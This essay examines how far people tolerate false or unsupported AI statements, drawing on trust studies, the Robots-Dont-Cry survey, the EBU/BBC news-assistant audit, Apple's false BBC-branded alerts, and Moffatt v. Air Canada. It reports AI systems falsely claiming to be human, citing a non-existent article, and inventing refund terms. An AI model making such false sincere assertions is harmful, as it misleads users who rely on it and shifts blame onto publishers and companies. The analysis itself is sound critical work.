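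In a second experiment, 38 people saw the conversation without the passage and chose which of two answers they trusted more. The researchers edited each pair to differ in only one respect, such as how much of the question the answer repeated ("The capital of Spain is Madrid" versus "It's Madrid"). Participants trusted the answer that repeated more of the question 58 per cent of the time and the other answer 32 per cent. They also trusted full sentences more than fragments, by 66 per cent to 26.

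All the answers in this experiment were faithful, and the researchers told participants so. The results show that wording affects trust when accuracy is equal, but not that good wording can make people trust a false answer. Citations may have a similar effect. *Lighthouse* (2026), a paper about a chatbot for exploring civil rights archives, cites earlier work in which citations increased people's trust in answers even when the citations were chosen at random. Those readers can't have been checking the citations carefully, so their trust is poor evidence that they would have accepted errors.

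### Claims that a machine cannot truthfully make

People can recognise some false statements without a source, such as a chatbot's claim to have a daughter. Gros, Li and Yu (2022) used such claims in *Robots-Dont-Cry* to ask people whether a machine could truthfully make a remark and, separately, whether they were comfortable with it doing so.

In the study, 286 people recruited online rated 880 short exchanges, each made up of one remark from a person and one reply. Raters imagined that the reply came from either a chatbot of the year 2027 or a humanoid robot, and scored it from 1 to 5 on each question. A reply counted as possible if its average and median scores were both at least 3. The same rule applied to comfort, so a neutral reaction counted as comfortable.

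| Source of the replies | Impossible for a machine |
|---|---|
| MultiWOZ (booking hotels, restaurants and so on) | Almost none |
| Conversations with a sympathetic listener | About 10% |
| Conversations asking for a charity donation | About 10% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | About 14% |
| Reddit | About 20% |
| Multi-Session Chat (strangers getting to know each other) | About 30% |
| Blender, a chatbot | About a third |
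| PersonaChat (one-line facts about a character) | About half |

The difference between answers to the two questions gives a rough measure of tolerance. Raters judged about half of the PersonaChat lines impossible for a machine to say truthfully, but only about 30 per cent made them uncomfortable. Raters therefore did not object to at least a fifth of the lines despite judging them impossible. For these lines n is close to 1, because raters recognised the problem, and r is well below 1.

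Raters' tolerance had limits. When a person wondered whether they were talking to a human or a computer and the chatbot replied "I think I'm a human", raters gave the reply 1.2 for possibility and 1.0, the lowest score available, for comfort. A chatbot's description of an older sister as its best friend scored 1.0 for possibility and 2.0 for comfort. Raters who explained their scores for claims about things like watching a video or listening to a song gave an average of 1.2 for possibility but 3.4 for comfort. There were only five such explanations, so this is weak evidence that people mind a harmless pretence less than a denial of being a machine.

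Ratings of Wizard of Wikipedia also suggest that researchers and users differ in what they tolerate. Dziri and colleagues' audit implies that about 32 per cent of the human replies in that dataset contained opinions or personal details that the source did not support. Gros and colleagues' raters considered only about 14 per cent of replies impossible for a machine. The samples were small and the raters different, but opinions probably explain much of the gap. A strict annotator marks "incredibly well written" as a hallucination, but an ordinary person may see no reason why a program shouldn't say that about a series.

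When Gros and colleagues told the largest GPT-3 model that it was an AI, raters still judged about 17 per cent of its replies impossible for a machine. The researchers chose some remarks because they were likely to provoke human-like claims, so the rate in ordinary use may have been lower. Current models follow such instructions much better.

These scores describe what people say about isolated excerpts, and people may behave differently in a real conversation. The Wizard of Wikipedia user happily kept chatting with a program that claimed to own a Kindle, but might have called the claim impossible or objected to it if asked directly. Gros and colleagues also discarded more than half of the survey responses for poor quality, and 80 of the 215 explanations they examined contained no clear reason.

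### News answers that readers trust without checking

Users have a harder time noticing errors in answers about news, because a false answer can sound as plausible as a true one. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) describes a test coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and led by the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20 per cent.

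The title of Ponsford (2025), *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, overstates the main result. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31 per cent of answers. Ponsford reports that this category includes answers that give no source as well as answers that the cited source doesn't support. An accurate answer without a link is flawed, but it doesn't misrepresent the news. Gemini also raised the average, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, compared with 37 per cent for Copilot, 36 for ChatGPT and 30 for Perplexity. The journalists carried out the main evaluation in May and June 2025, and developers have since replaced these models.

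Some of the errors would be hard for a reader to spot. Asked whether Turkey is in the EU, ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". Neither the article nor an official policy of that name exists. The link made the answer look better sourced than one with no link, and a reader would have had to click on it to discover that the article didn't exist.

In a six-country survey, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that only a third of people consistently followed the links in AI-generated search answers, while 28 per cent rarely or never did. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42 per cent said they always or often clicked through to the original, according to figures from the institute's *Digital News Report 2026* cited by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

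This affects when an unsupported statement is worth making, because uncaught errors do more harm than caught ones. Suppose, very optimistically, that the 42 per cent who usually click catch every error and that nobody else catches any. With the invented values used earlier (20 units of harm for an uncaught error, 1 for a caught one and a benefit of 1 for a true statement), the average harm per error is 12.0, so a statement would need to be at least 92 per cent likely to be true. In practice some people click only to read more, so users would catch fewer errors and the threshold would be higher.

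Trust surveys give very different results depending on the question. The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey found that 50 per cent of people who encountered AI search answers trusted them. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports BBC research in which just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. But Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026) reports that a fifth of people globally, and only 6 per cent in the UK, trust chatbot answers. A person who distrusts chatbots in general may still expect one to condense an article correctly, and people who use these answers are likely to trust them more than people who don't.

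None of these figures measures tolerance directly. Someone who believes that AI summaries are accurate hasn't accepted any errors, because they don't expect to find any. The Reuters Institute's finding about serious subjects is more relevant. People said that their trust depended on the stakes, and many reported checking answers on health or politics through other sources. This fits the rule's emphasis on stakes rather than the type of task. These habits are self-reported, though, so people may not check as often as they say.

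The BBC also asked 2,000 people in the UK who was responsible for errors in AI-generated news. Ponsford reports that 36 per cent thought AI companies should ensure accuracy and 31 per cent wanted the government or regulators to set and enforce rules. But 35 per cent instinctively agreed that the news source should also be held responsible, even though it hadn't written the summary. An AI company's tolerance for error therefore harms publishers, because some readers blame them.

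### False alerts under the BBC's logo

Cases from deployed products are a biased sample because people don't file complaints about correct summaries. These cases can't show how often products fail, but they do show who objected to an error and how the developer responded, which surveys can cover only hypothetically.

In December 2024 an iPhone feature that summarised notifications showed some users a false alert that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The alert carried the BBC's logo. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists two more false alerts under the same logo: that Luke Littler had won the world darts final, before it was played, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

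The feature affected the *New York Times* as well as the BBC. Willison (2024) describes how it reduced a *Times* headline about an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested". This is an intrinsic hallucination, and an easy one to make when a program can use only a few words. The dispute over true additions is irrelevant here, since an alert this short has little room for background. Willison understood that the feature ran a small model, with about 3 billion parameters, on the phone itself, and concluded that summarising headlines this way without human review was irresponsible.

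According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the broadcaster complained in December, and in January Apple promised an update that would make clearer when AI had written a summary. Media outlets and press groups said this didn't go far enough, and on 16 January 2025 Apple announced that it would suspend the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

Apple pulled its AI summaries of news notifications after a series of false headlines but kept summaries for other apps. Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* reports that Apple added a warning there that the feature was still in development and could make mistakes. Both uses are summarisation, so the task can't explain why the feature was acceptable, with a warning, for other notifications but not for news.

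Attribution explains it better. A false headline under the BBC's logo tells readers that the BBC reported something it didn't, and the survey suggests that about a third of UK adults would hold the BBC responsible. A clumsy summary of a friend's message also misstates its source, but the recipient will probably open the message anyway and can ask the friend what it meant. The publishers whose names Apple had used put the strongest pressure on the company, and they had more to lose than most people reading the alerts.

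### Sports reports that were too dull

The best-known failure of automated sports reporting involved prose that was poor rather than false. In August 2023 the US newspaper group Gannett paused its use of LedeAI, a program that wrote up high-school games from their scores, after readers mocked its reports online. They ridiculed the stock phrases, the lack of detail about the games, and one report that had template labels in place of the teams' mascot names.

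The slot error rate counts the missing mascots as omissions but finds no error in a repetitive account of a correct score. The reports still failed, even though they were faithful to the score. Readers of sports news evidently expect some engagement too, so dullness counts against a report much as it does in chat, according to the survey by Ji and colleagues. A newspaper could not solve this problem by letting the program invent a dramatic late goal, because players and parents who had been at the game would notice.

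### A chatbot's answer about a refund

A company can be as responsible for what its chatbot says as for its printed policy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the reduced fares available after a death in the family, on the day Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

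The airline's policy ruled this out, and the chatbot's reply linked to a page which said that customers could not claim the fare after travelling. If we treat that page as the source, the reply is an intrinsic hallucination, like giving the wrong price for a hotel. However, the reply may not have come from a language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and in 2022 many company chatbots still used answers staff had written in advance.

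Moffatt bought two flights, applied for the reduction within a week and spent months trying to get it. Air Canada admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay. It told the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

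Rivers decided the case under the law of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Rivers found all five. Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt for relying on the chatbot's answer, which in this case cost about as much as honouring it. The answer didn't become a term of the contract, although summaries of the case sometimes suggest it did.

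The finding on reliance bears most directly on tolerance. Air Canada pointed out that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that the company had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another, and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. An easy way to check an answer can reduce the harm of an error, but it didn't excuse Air Canada's error.

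The tribunal awarded only 650.88 Canadian dollars plus interest and fees, and its decisions don't bind the courts. The award also seems to be 20 dollars too low. The listed fares, taxes and charges add up to 670.88 dollars, but two of the decision's totals are each 10 dollars out in the airline's favour. People writing from figures make calculation errors too, and readers can find these only because the decision lists all the figures.

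### Statements that users know are fiction

The standard for conversation on a companion app is very different. Character.AI lets users chat with invented characters and has displayed a notice telling them to treat everything a character says as fiction. A user chatting with a pirate wants to hear claims such as having sailed round Cape Horn, even though they are false and no source supports them.

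The tests in *Moffatt* help explain why it is acceptable for the pirate to say this but not for an airline's chatbot to invent a refund. Nobody would act on the pirate's claim, so there is no reasonable reliance and no loss. The user also knows in advance that the claim is made up. In the earlier formula, n is close to 1 and r is close to 0, which is tolerance in the full sense.

A fiction notice suits the pirate's stories but works less well for other statements in the same conversation. A user might tell the pirate about a real illness and ask how much of a medicine is safe to take. A notice at the edge of the screen may not stop a worried person from believing a wrong answer.

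Apple's warning that summaries could contain errors is even weaker, because it doesn't identify which statements may be false. Readers can either check everything or ignore the warning. A pirate story is no worse for being untrue, but someone who wants to know what a message says has no use for a summary they can't believe.

### Written rules for an assistant that does every task

A user may now ask one assistant to summarise a report, describe a spreadsheet and play a fictional character in a single conversation, so its developer can't set the standard by task alone. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, bases the standard on the kind of statement the model is making. Its rules on honesty apply to sincere assertions, meaning claims that the model puts forward as true. Brainstorming, writing a persuasive essay and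 role-play that the user has set up don't count as lying.

The document is strict about sincere assertions in every kind of conversation. It rules out white lies, serious lies, and false impressions that the model deliberately creates through selective framing. A model may take on a persona, but it should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The raters in Gros and colleagues' study would probably agree, given how they scored the chatbot that claimed to be human.

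These rules deal mainly with deception, but most hallucinations are mistakes, such as misreading a table and reporting 59 points instead of 46. The relevant requirement for mistakes is calibration, which means expressing no more confidence than the evidence supports. This corresponds to estimating p correctly in the rule for unsupported statements, but it doesn't determine how high p must be before the model should speak. A developer has to set that threshold based on the stakes, or let the businesses that use the model set it.

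A rule about sincerity also doesn't determine what a summary may add. Adding the year of the London mayoral election would be sincere and true, but unless the model marked it as background, readers could wrongly think the article gave the year. Users who want nothing from outside the document have to ask for that.

The rule is stricter about small talk than the research on engagement would suggest. If a user asks the assistant to play a surfer, it can describe the hidden cove near its home. If the user has only mentioned surfing, the same description would be a sincere assertion that the assistant knows to be false. Leaving it out might make the conversation a little less fun, but the assistant can still ask where the user surfs or offer to play a surfer.
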